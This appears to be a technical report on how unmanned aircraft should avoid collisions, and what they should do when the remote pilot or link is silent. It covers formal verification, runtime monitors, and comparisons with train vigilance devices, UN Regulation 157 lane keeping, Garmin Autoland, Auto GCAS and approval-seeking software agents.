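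| Inhibit region | The aircraft descends too close to the ground | Left to the designer |
| Higher-priority alert | The aircraft is about to stall | The recovery from that danger |

When the automation in a crewed aircraft is switched off, somebody in the cockpit takes control. An unmanned aircraft that has lost its link has nobody to take over, so its rules need to specify what it does after stopping a manoeuvre as well as when to stop. For instance, the designer could make the aircraft level off at an inhibit height and hold its heading until the intruder has passed.

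Warnings of a stall or windshear (a sudden change in wind speed or direction) take priority over the advisory. An aircraft that stalls during an ordered climb has to lower its nose, even if the intruder is below, because it would otherwise lose height without control. Terrain warnings also take priority over TCAS II in crewed aircraft. The advisory may still be active after the aircraft recovers, so the software needs a rule for whether to resume following it.

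After "clear of conflict", the original conflict may return if the aircraft turns back to its old route too soon, and other traffic may have moved onto that route. The draft requirements therefore let a new advisory, or a stall, windshear or terrain alert, interrupt an automatic return. Otherwise the return continues until the pilot disengages it or the aircraft has rejoined its course.

### The missing rules for returning

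Scheff found the requirements for automatic avoidance fairly complete but saw large gaps in those for automatic return. No document specified how to work out the manoeuvres. Scheff also reported no source for how to start the return, although the 2008 research paper specifies that it should begin once the conflict is over. Only two of the seven FAA test sites for unmanned aircraft used automatic avoidance, and none used automatic return. Rules for autopilots and automatic landing were only a partial guide, because their designers had assumed that a crew would set up the system and switch it off if necessary.

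One unanswered question was which course the aircraft should rejoin. The review mentions both the original course and the one currently assigned, which differ if the controller has given a new instruction during the encounter. The pilot can enter the new course if the link is working, but if the link has failed, the aircraft has only the original course and its lost-link procedure. The controllers at Rotterdam preferred an automatic return to the approved lost-link altitude.

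Later standards have filled some gaps, but it isn't clear that they have filled this one. DO-365 permits automatic responses to advisories, but DO-386, the ACAS Xu standard, doesn't cover them. During the final review of DO-386, some reviewers objected that ACAS Xu had no description of its own operating environment. According to the minutes (RTCA, 2021), the committee answered that it relies on SC-228's description. A manufacturer therefore has to combine several documents to specify the complete function.

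The SC-228 work plan from RTCA (2026) includes DO-365D, the next edition of DO-365, and new standards for detect and avoid during taxiing and for navigation during automatic taxiing. It is unclear whether DO-365D will specify how an aircraft should return to course after automatic avoidance.

### What the pilot and controller must be told

The requirements in Scheff's review cover the pilot's display at each stage. The controller's information comes from the pilot, under ICAO's procedures for advisories.

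| Stage | Remote pilot's display | Pilot's report to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The path and speed the aircraft will fly | None, since there is no time to ask for clearance |
| During | The actual path, any deviation from the planned one, the commands sent, and the state of the autopilot and TCAS | The aircraft is responding to an advisory |
| After | The end of the manoeuvre, any change of autopilot mode, and the planned return | The aircraft is clear of conflict and is returning to its clearance, or has resumed it |

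Once an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from traffic affected by the manoeuvre. The controller normally resumes responsibility after the pilot reports that the aircraft is back on its clearance and the controller acknowledges the report. If the link is lost, the pilot doesn't know when the aircraft leaves its clearance or returns to it, and can't report either.

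The aircraft's transponder could fill part of this gap, because it doesn't use the command link. TCAS II already passes its advisories to the transponder, which can send them to ground radar. The controller benefits only if the radar screen shows them.

Somebody also has to reconstruct the event afterwards. The FAA's *AC 90 120*, which is guidance for crewed aircraft, has a section on reporting advisories and a report form. A remote pilot who had no link could complete such a form only from the aircraft's records, but Scheff's tables contain no requirement to keep any. A useful record would include the sensor data, the advisory, the aircraft's response, the state of the link and the condition that ended the manoeuvre, all timestamped.

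The record should also show the software's reason for acting. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored with one that speeds to avoid an accident. Similarly, an aircraft might turn left because the intruder is turning left, or because a faulty sensor reports that it is. The flight path would be the same in both cases, but in the second the sensor would need repair.

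### A software pilot with beliefs, goals and plans

Written limits are useful only if the software obeys them. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues from the University of Liverpool and its partners tested whether they could prove this for a program that makes a pilot's decisions. The program, which they call the Executive, decides when to taxi, cruise or avoid traffic, while a separate flight control system moves the control surfaces.

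The Executive's program has parts called beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a stored statement, such as "an intruder is approaching". A goal is an outcome the program works towards, such as completing the mission. A plan specifies what to do when a certain event occurs and certain beliefs or goals are present. Under one plan in an earlier version, if an object approaches head-on during normal flight, the Executive sets the direction to "right" and enters an emergency avoidance phase.

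The researchers wrote the rules of the air in temporal logic, which describes how statements hold over time. One property reads

□( B(exec, intruderAircraft) ⇒ ◇ B(exec, flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)) )

The square means "always", the diamond "eventually", the arrow "implies", and B(exec, …) "the Executive believes that …". The whole formula means that whenever the Executive believes an intruder is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has entered the emergency avoidance phase.

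A model checker then examines every path the program can take within the model. When two events are possible, such as an intruder appearing or not appearing, it follows both. If it finds a path that breaks the property, it reports the steps that led there. A simulation tests only the paths that somebody chose or that occurred by chance. Checking every path can take a long time, because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of branches.

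Webster and colleagues wrote 23 properties, based on the rules of the air and on interviews about good piloting. The property above represents three rules: turn right when meeting another aircraft head-on, do everything possible to avoid a collision, and don't fly dangerously close to others. One formula is enough because the researchers assume that, once the avoidance phase begins, a separate planner chooses a safe turn to the right and the flight control system flies it. The proof doesn't cover either component.

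"Eventually" also sets no deadline, so an Executive that waited ten minutes would satisfy the property. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, describe logics with time limits. In such a logic, the five-second limit for starting an advisory could be written as

□( advisory ⇒ ◇[0,5] manoeuvreStarted )

Some rules are much harder to translate. Sogokon and colleagues point out that rules written for people can have several meanings, and that requirements based on a pilot's skill can't currently be expressed this way.

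### What model checking proved

*Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the first Liverpool study, by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, used three rules. An aircraft must turn right when it meets another head-on, make left turns near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and get permission before taxiing. The first two rules can conflict, so the software gave priority to avoiding a collision. When the researchers deliberately removed that priority, the model checker found the resulting error, in which the aircraft began to turn right and then turned left to follow its route.

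They then let the aircraft turn left if the intruder was clearly turning left, as a sensible pilot would. This violated the original property, so they rewrote it to depend on the intruder's intention, and the new program passed. People still had to judge whether the exception was wise, because the model checker had confirmed only that the program matched it.

The later study found an error in the Executive, which received the fuel level at three points in the flight but deleted the old figure at only two of them. It could therefore hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route for which the aircraft had too little fuel. The error had not appeared in simulated flights because the aircraft always carried enough. After the researchers corrected it, the model checker took almost two hours to confirm the property on every path.

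Webster and colleagues needed a model with positions and speeds to check the minimum distance of 500 feet. In it, an intruder approached head-on at the same height and never changed course. They varied the sensor's range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the aircraft stayed at least 500 feet from the intruder in every case. At the longest range, it came no closer than 1,129 feet.

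A detailed flight simulator gave only 820 feet for the same encounter. In the model, the aircraft changed heading instantly, whereas in the simulator it turned at 0.83 degrees per second. Adding the turn rate reduced the model's figure to 929 feet, and the property still held. Omitting the turn rate had overstated the distance by 200 feet, which would have mattered if the true distance had been close to 500 feet.

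Formal checks can also find gaps in the limits. Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, developed avoidance software using the process in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. When they checked the written requirements, they found a case in which the system identified a threat but started no manoeuvre. The requirements didn't specify exactly when to start a manoeuvre, which of several threats to handle first, or when to change or end a manoeuvre. After the team rewrote them, the checking tool found no further counterexample. It searched only small cases, with a size limit of five, so this result is weaker than a proof for any number of aircraft.

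### Proving that an ACAS X advisory is safe

ACAS X looks up its decisions in a table that is too large to check entry by entry. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, a 2021 paper, counts more than 29 million regions in the table and at least half a trillion cases. Researchers therefore write proofs about the advisories instead, using a safe region, which is the set of situations in which following an advisory will avoid a collision without any further advisory.

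*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the main theorem. With L for "this advisory is safe", it has the form

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)\*] nocol

If the encounter starts under suitable conditions with a safe advisory, the aircraft will not collide, no matter how many times the cycle in brackets repeats. In each cycle, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test L or keeps the current one ("skip"). The aircraft then accelerate and move.

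The pilot's reaction time affects the region. In a simplified example, an intruder approaches head-on at the same height with a closing speed of 400 knots, and the advisory is to climb at 1,000 feet per minute. The aircraft must climb 100 feet, which takes 6 seconds, before the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet. If the response takes 5 seconds, the advisory is safe only when the intruder is at least 7,900 feet away. If an autopilot responds in one second, 5,200 feet is enough. A proof that assumes a five-second response doesn't cover a remote pilot whose command takes 5.4 seconds to arrive.

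The 2021 work models several participants making independent decisions, which is more realistic than modelling a single decision-maker. But its theorem covers only vertical advisories inside the safe region, so it doesn't prove that ACAS Xu's turns are safe. To apply the theorem to a real system, engineers have to check whether the table ever selects an advisory outside that region.

### Monitors that take over during flight

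When software is too complex to prove safe before flight, engineers can add a run-time monitor that checks the aircraft's behaviour as it flies. In an arrangement called Simplex, a complex controller normally flies the aircraft, and a simple, verified controller takes over when the monitor detects that the aircraft is about to break a limit. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) cites ASTM F3269 as the standard that brought this approach to unmanned aircraft.

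The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the aircraft. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses 25 feet during a one-second delay. If it then pulls up at a quarter of g, it loses another 39 feet before it stops descending. The monitor must therefore switch at least 64 feet above the minimum height, plus a margin for sensor errors.

A safety filter avoids such a sudden switch by changing commands only as much as necessary. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies one type, based on control barrier functions, to the VISTA F-16, a research jet. For a minimum height, the rule could be

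descent rate ≤ k × height above the minimum

When k is 0.05 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 3,000 feet per minute when it is 1,000 feet above the minimum, up to 600 feet per minute when it is 200 feet above, and not at all when it is at the minimum.

Both methods suit limits on height, speed or bank angle, for which a safe correction is usually clear. Avoiding other aircraft is harder, because no simple manoeuvre is always safe. A backup controller that always climbs could climb into a third aircraft or undo a coordinated descent.

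The monitor can also contain errors. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents a tool that checks whether a monitor's program matches its specification. One of its test cases is a monitor for loss of well clear, which calculates whether two aircraft are converging horizontally and vertically. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* warns that an attacker who can reach the aircraft's software may also be able to disable a software monitor, so it puts the final safeguard outside the digital system.

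### Where the guarantees stop

A proof that a collision is impossible holds only while its assumptions do. If there are four assumptions, and each fails in one encounter in 1,000, the chance that at least one fails is at most four in 1,000. The proof is still valuable because engineers then know which four things to measure, but it doesn't make the aircraft safer than its sensors, planner and flight controls allow.

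The Liverpool property specifies what the Executive does when it believes there is an intruder, so an aircraft satisfies it even if its sensors detect nothing or it manoeuvres for a false radar track. Webster and colleagues assumed accurate sensors in these checks, and their 500-foot test used a simple sensor that reported any aircraft within range, whether or not it was on a collision course.

In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues also tried a sensor that detected an approaching object 95% of the time. The aircraft then obeyed the head-on rule from start to finish on only 87% of possible paths, weighted by probability. The figure is below 95% probably because a path can contain several encounters. With three encounters, the chance of detecting every object would be 0.95³, or about 86%.

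The same paper notes that a single failure with catastrophic consequences should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. If an aircraft met a dangerous intruder every 1,000 hours, a sensor that detects 95% of them would miss one every 20,000 hours on average. A proof about the Executive's decisions would not prevent any of the resulting collisions, though other layers of protection would prevent many of them.

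A run-time monitor may not help either if it uses the same data as the main controller. If a faulty sensor places the intruder a mile from its true position, both can calculate correctly from that data and still reach the wrong result. EUROCONTROL's requirements, which Scheff includes, therefore call for independent systems and reliable shared data. Separate sensors reduce this risk, but they add weight, use power and may give conflicting readings.

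Testing with imperfect data can expose some of these problems. A supplement to DO-365B, listed in RTCA's *Upcoming Events*, provides the true paths of aircraft and degraded versions that represent what sensors would report. Developers can use them to check how a system handles the kinds of error in the files. But an unusual reflection, or one aircraft that appears as two, may still produce an encounter that is in neither the test files nor the model.

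## How do other systems act when a human does not answer?

Designers of trains, cars, light aircraft and fighter jets have had to decide what the machine should do when the person in charge doesn't respond. Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer and ask a person before certain steps, have faced the same decision. Some of these systems wait indefinitely and others take over within seconds, depending mostly on whether they can stop safely.

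### Trains and software agents

A train vigilance device checks that the driver is still able to act by requiring a movement rather than a decision. Peter and colleagues describe the German version, the SIFA, in which the driver holds down a control and must release it briefly at least once every 30 seconds. If the driver keeps holding it, a lamp lights at 30 seconds, a horn sounds at 32.5 seconds, and the train brakes automatically at 35 seconds. If the driver lets go for more than five seconds, the emergency brake comes on.

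The two rules cover both a driver who falls away from the controls and releases the pedal and one who slumps onto the pedal and keeps it pressed. A device that required only steady pressure would not detect the second case.

Modern devices follow the same pattern. EKE-Electronics' *VCS* describes the company's own system, which starts monitoring the driver above 10 km/h. If the driver does nothing, a light flashes, then a bell rings, then the emergency brake engages. The train also brakes if the device loses power.

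In the 35 seconds before the brakes come on, a train travelling at 160 km/h covers nearly 1.6 kilometres. It then needs about another kilometre to stop if it slows by 1 metre per second every second. Railways can accept this distance because the rails steer the train and the signalling keeps other trains off the track it occupies. A stopped train is usually safe, unless it is on fire in a tunnel. A needless stop mostly causes delay, so the device can brake whenever there is doubt about whether the driver is alert.

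The device can't detect whether the driver is paying attention, because a drowsy driver may release the pedal out of habit and still miss a signal. A ground control station could use a similar check on a remote pilot, with the same weakness. A 35-second cycle would be too slow if it started only once a collision threatened. If it ran throughout the flight, it might already have detected the pilot's absence before an intruder appeared, and the aircraft could then manoeuvre without waiting for an answer.

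Software agents are under even less time pressure. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits a program's files and runs commands on the developer's computer. Typically it can read files freely but has to ask before it changes them, runs a command or contacts an outside service. Its request shows the proposed action, and the user can approve it once, approve all similar actions or refuse. If the user doesn't answer, the agent waits. In unattended runs, where nobody can answer, a common default is to refuse any action that the user hasn't approved beforehand. This is management by consent, so the agent treats the lack of an answer as a refusal.

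When a software agent is working with files, waiting for the user to answer does little harm because the files will normally still be there an hour later. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and one that is responding to an attack on a server may lose data while it waits. The user's silence is a poor reason to stop in these cases, so the user should decide before the task starts what the agent may finish alone.

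A user who sees dozens of approval prompts in an hour may start approving them without reading, which gives the agent permission without any real human check. Standing permissions reduce the number of prompts, but they let the agent take more actions that nobody reviews individually. If a colleague edits the same file before the user responds, the approved action may no longer be the right one, just as a remote pilot's command may be out of date when it reaches the aircraft.

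### A car that asks its driver to take over

Stopping is riskier for a car on a motorway, where other drivers may not expect it. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without further input from the driver. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, but amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h.

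When the car's automated driving system can't continue, for instance because of roadworks or a failed sensor, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. The request combines a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Within 4 seconds it must become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include vibration or another signal the driver can feel. The system keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't take over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began.

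The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill. It is designed to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in its own lane or, if it can change lanes, somewhere safer, such as the hard shoulder. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres in the first 10 seconds and another 160 metres during nine seconds of braking.

After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin immediately, because the system may be unable to drive safely for another 10 seconds. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. The same backwards calculation sets an unmanned aircraft's wait time.

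The next supplements to the regulation go to a vote in March 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), they concern approval procedures and safety management, so they probably will not change these times.

The car also checks that its driver is available before a takeover is needed. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and after at most 15 seconds it requests that the driver take over. If the driver falls asleep just after passing the check, the car could take about 64 seconds to stop from 130 km/h: 30 for the check to expire, 15 for the warning, 10 for the request and nine for braking. This delay is acceptable because the car still steers and monitors traffic, whereas an unmanned aircraft that holds its course while waiting for approval takes no action to avoid the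 intruder.

The regulation has a separate rule for imminent collisions. If the car can't avoid a crash by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared, it must immediately brake as hard as necessary or, where appropriate, swerve. At 130 km/h, the car reaches that threshold about 130 metres from a stationary obstacle. Without braking, it would hit the obstacle in 3.6 seconds, so it can't wait 10 seconds for the driver. An unmanned aircraft likewise needs a much shorter deadline for avoiding traffic than for declaring a lost link.

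UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. Some vehicles will have no driver who can take over, so they will have to find a safe way to end the journey by themselves, as an unmanned aircraft must when its link fails.

### The first emergency use of Autoland

For an aircraft, the nearest equivalent of stopping is landing. Autoland, which the avionics company Garmin introduced in 2019, can land some light aircraft and small turboprops without the pilot's help. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) says the system can start when someone on board presses a button, when the pilot has not interacted with the aircraft for a certain period, or when the cabin loses pressure. It then chooses an airport, flies there,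 broadcasts its intentions by radio, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025. Two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, from Aspen in Colorado with no passengers. As they climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. They put on their oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed the aircraft there safely.

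The system's radio messages announced "pilot incapacitation", but both pilots were conscious. Chris Townsley, chief executive of the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said they had decided to leave the system engaged and monitor it because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, they didn't know why the pressure had failed, and the emergency system was "binary (all-or-nothing)". He said they were ready to fly manually if it malfunctioned. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* also reports, citing the operator, that the crew deliberately left the system in control.

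This account comes from the pilots' employer, which had an interest in showing that they had stayed in command. It has some independent support from another pilot, who told AIN that he had heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask, report a loss of cabin pressure. That at least shows that one of the King Air's pilots could still speak.

If the account is right, the pilots did nothing because they had decided to let the system continue. A sensor could detect the loss of pressure but not why the pilots left the controls alone, yet the radio message presented a guess about their condition as a fact. The transponder code for a lost link, 7400, means only that the link has failed, which the aircraft can check. A message that gave the cause of the activation, such as low cabin pressure, would have been more accurate than one that described the pilots' condition.

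The all-or-nothing design also affected their choice, because taking over would have meant giving up the automatic landing in bad weather and with an unexplained fault. A remote pilot would face a similar choice if cancelling one automatic climb also disarmed collision avoidance for the rest of the flight. An override that stopped only the current manoeuvre would make it easier for the pilot to act on what they know without losing protection later in the flight.

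Autoland suits emergencies in which the aircraft has time to reach a runway. In one broadcast, the King Air was two miles from the airport but 19 minutes from landing. It flew a wide circle before lining up with the runway, and the tower controller told another pilot to hold because the airport was closed. The landing therefore depended on people keeping other aircraft out of the way. An unmanned aircraft with a lost link can end its flight the same way, but it may meet an intruder long before it reaches a runway.

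### A fighter jet that waits until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground. Pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns, or become too disoriented or preoccupied to notice they are descending. Such crashes, in which nothing is wrong with the aircraft, account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to US Air Force figures in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA.

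Before the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), ground collision systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) gives three reasons why warnings were not enough. False alarms made pilots trust them less, an unconscious pilot couldn't respond, and a conscious one might misread the warning or fly the wrong manoeuvre. Auto GCAS acts without waiting for a response. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, unless the pilot overrides it.

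Its designers ranked three principles in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and if the system often interrupted them, some would switch it off and lose its protection.

The designers therefore had to find out how late a recovery must start for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. Test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The designers measured this limit in time, whereas earlier work had used height above the ground.

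Auto GCAS has to act within the resulting "nuisance budget". This period begins when a recovery would no longer feel premature and ends when the hardest possible recovery would only just clear the ground.

A simplified calculation shows how short that interval can be. In a dive with the wings already level, the height an aircraft loses while pulling up is roughly

height lost = v² × (1 − cos γ) / (g × (n − 1))

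Here v is the speed, γ the dive angle, g the acceleration due to gravity and n the load factor, which is 5 for a 5 g pull. At 450 knots in a 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses about 600 feet during the pull-up. It is descending at 380 feet per second, so the last moment to pull up comes about 1.6 seconds before it would hit the ground. If pilots accepted a recovery that began up to 1.5 seconds before that moment, the system could start the pull-up at about 1,170 feet, or 3.1 seconds before impact. An aircraft that first had to spend a second rolling upright would need another 380 feet.

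A gentler recovery would have to start earlier, because at 3 g the same aircraft would lose about 1,200 feet, twice as much. Pilots therefore want the manoeuvre to be late and hard. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a consensus that a nuisance-free recovery is "timely and aggressive" and should use the strongest command the aircraft allows.

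Other requirements restrict when the system may act. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), it must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. These limits make sense with a pilot on board, who can usually fly the aircraft. On an unmanned aircraft with a lost link, switching off automatic avoidance after a sensor fault would leave nothing to prevent a collision. Its designer might prefer a degraded response to none, provided the remaining sensors could still show which way was safe.

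### Twelve aircraft saved

Flight tests of Auto GCAS that ended in autumn 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. The system entered service on F-16s in late 2014. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre and the jet dived towards the ground. Auto GCAS began the recovery, and the student woke up and pulled harder.

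The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave the same totals, but as minimums, when announcing that Israel would install the system on its F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported the announcement on 2 December. The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy also plans to fit the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

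The manufacturer's count is convincing for individual cases, because an unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have died without the system. But it doesn't give a success rate, which would also require the number of crashes in which the system was on and failed. Judging the system's drawbacks would require the number of needless recoveries. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. These pilots had seen it work many times, so ordinary squadron pilots might take longer to trust it.

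Pilots can also trust an automatic recovery system too much. Two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's display move towards each other as a recovery approaches, so that the manoeuvre doesn't surprise the pilot. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the marks to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would. A remote pilot might similarly leave a conflict unresolved for too long, knowing that the aircraft will eventually climb by itself.

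The same idea could work on slower civil aircraft. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, propose a way to certify it for light aircraft using already approved autopilots. An experimental version produced few nuisance recoveries in 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. The FAA sponsored the work but has not adopted the proposal as policy. LeClair and colleagues look to existing guidance on TCAS II for a way to weigh lives saved against the risk of a harmful manoeuvre.

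### Why an unmanned aircraft cannot wait as long

Auto GCAS can act late and raise few false alarms because the jet can manoeuvre so hard. The unmanned aircraft in the earlier time budget climbs at 1,000 feet per minute, so it needs 30 seconds to gain 500 feet and must begin at least that long before the two aircraft would meet. An intruder turning at the standard rate could change its heading by 90 degrees in that time. Some climbs would therefore prove unnecessary, and the unmanned aircraft couldn't avoid them simply by waiting.

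The ground is also easier to predict than another aircraft. It doesn't move, the jet carries a digital map of it, and a wings-level pull-up normally leads away from it. An intruder can climb into the path of an aircraft that is climbing to avoid it. If the two aircraft's systems have coordinated a pair of gentler manoeuvres, the hardest manoeuvre isn't always the safest. Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed Auto ACAS, a companion system that prevents collisions between fighters, and combined it with Auto GCAS. Those fighters are more agile than a large surveillance drone.

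### Taking control back

All five systems let a person intervene, but the car's regulation restricts intervention the most during an emergency. The driver can normally take over by steering, but the input must be strong and long enough to rule out accidental input, such as a knock against the wheel. If the driver's input would create an imminent risk of collision, the car may reduce its effect or ignore it. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may also delay switching the system off until the danger has passed.

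A similar rule for unmanned aircraft would block a remote pilot's command to descend into an intruder. This could help when commands arrive late, but the aircraft would have to judge the risk using its own sensors, and the pilot may be objecting because of a hill or a third aircraft that those sensors have missed. The pilot would keep more authority if the rule blocked only commands that would themselves cause a collision and still let the pilot stop the avoidance manoeuvre.

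The systems also differ in what happens afterwards. Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground. Autoland can leave the aircraft on the runway with its engines off. After a minimum-risk manoeuvre, the car stays still until someone drives it, and the lane keeping system won't work again until the engine has been restarted. After an emergency manoeuvre, the system keeps driving, and if the car has crossed into another lane, the system aims to return it to its original lane.

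After an avoidance manoeuvre, an unmanned aircraft is in much the same position as the car that has swerved, because it still has to rejoin its path. The pilot decides how it does this or, if the link is lost, the aircraft follows a programmed return.

### Silence where nothing can stop

Once a train or a car has stopped, or a software agent is waiting, there is usually nothing more to decide right away. The result may be inconvenient, but a person can sort it out later, so the system can safely treat silence as a refusal to continue. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of stopping. If it holds its course, it keeps moving towards the intruder at the same speed. Holding course is therefore also a choice, and the designer has to compare its risk with that of a climb or a turn.

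Even so, an unmanned aircraft can treat silence at the early alerts much as a software agent does, but at a resolution advisory it has to act more like the fighter jet. The table therefore lists the two stages separately, and assumes the aircraft follows its advisories automatically.

| System | What silence means | What sets the deadline | Fallback | Can the human override it? | How control returns |
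|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train vigilance device | The driver may be incapacitated | A fixed cycle, 35 seconds in the German device | Emergency braking | Yes, by responding before the brakes come on | A person restarts the train |
| Software agent asking for approval | No | Usually nothing | Wait, or refuse the action if running unattended | Yes, at any time | The user answers or gives a new instruction |
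| Lane keeping under Regulation 157 | The driver has not taken over | At least 10 seconds after the request, but no wait if a collision is imminent | Slow to a standstill | Yes, with limits when a collision is imminent | The driver takes over, during the manoeuvre or after the stop |
| Garmin Autoland | The pilot may be incapacitated | A set period without pilot input; loss of cabin pressure also triggers it | Land at a suitable airport | Yes | The pilot takes over in flight, or the flight ends on the runway |
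| Auto GCAS | Yes, the recovery goes ahead | The last moment at which a hard pull-up clears the ground, with a small allowance | Roll level and pull up at 5 g | Yes | Automatically, once the aircraft is clear of the ground |
| Unmanned aircraft, early alert | No, the aircraft holds its course | The time left before a resolution advisory | Rely on the later advisory | The pilot can order a manoeuvre if the link works | The pilot still has control, unless the link is lost |
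| Unmanned aircraft, resolution advisory | Yes, the manoeuvre goes ahead | The estimated time to closest approach | Climb, descend or, with ACAS Xu, turn | Only if the link works and the command arrives in time | To the pilot, or through a programmed return if the link is lost |
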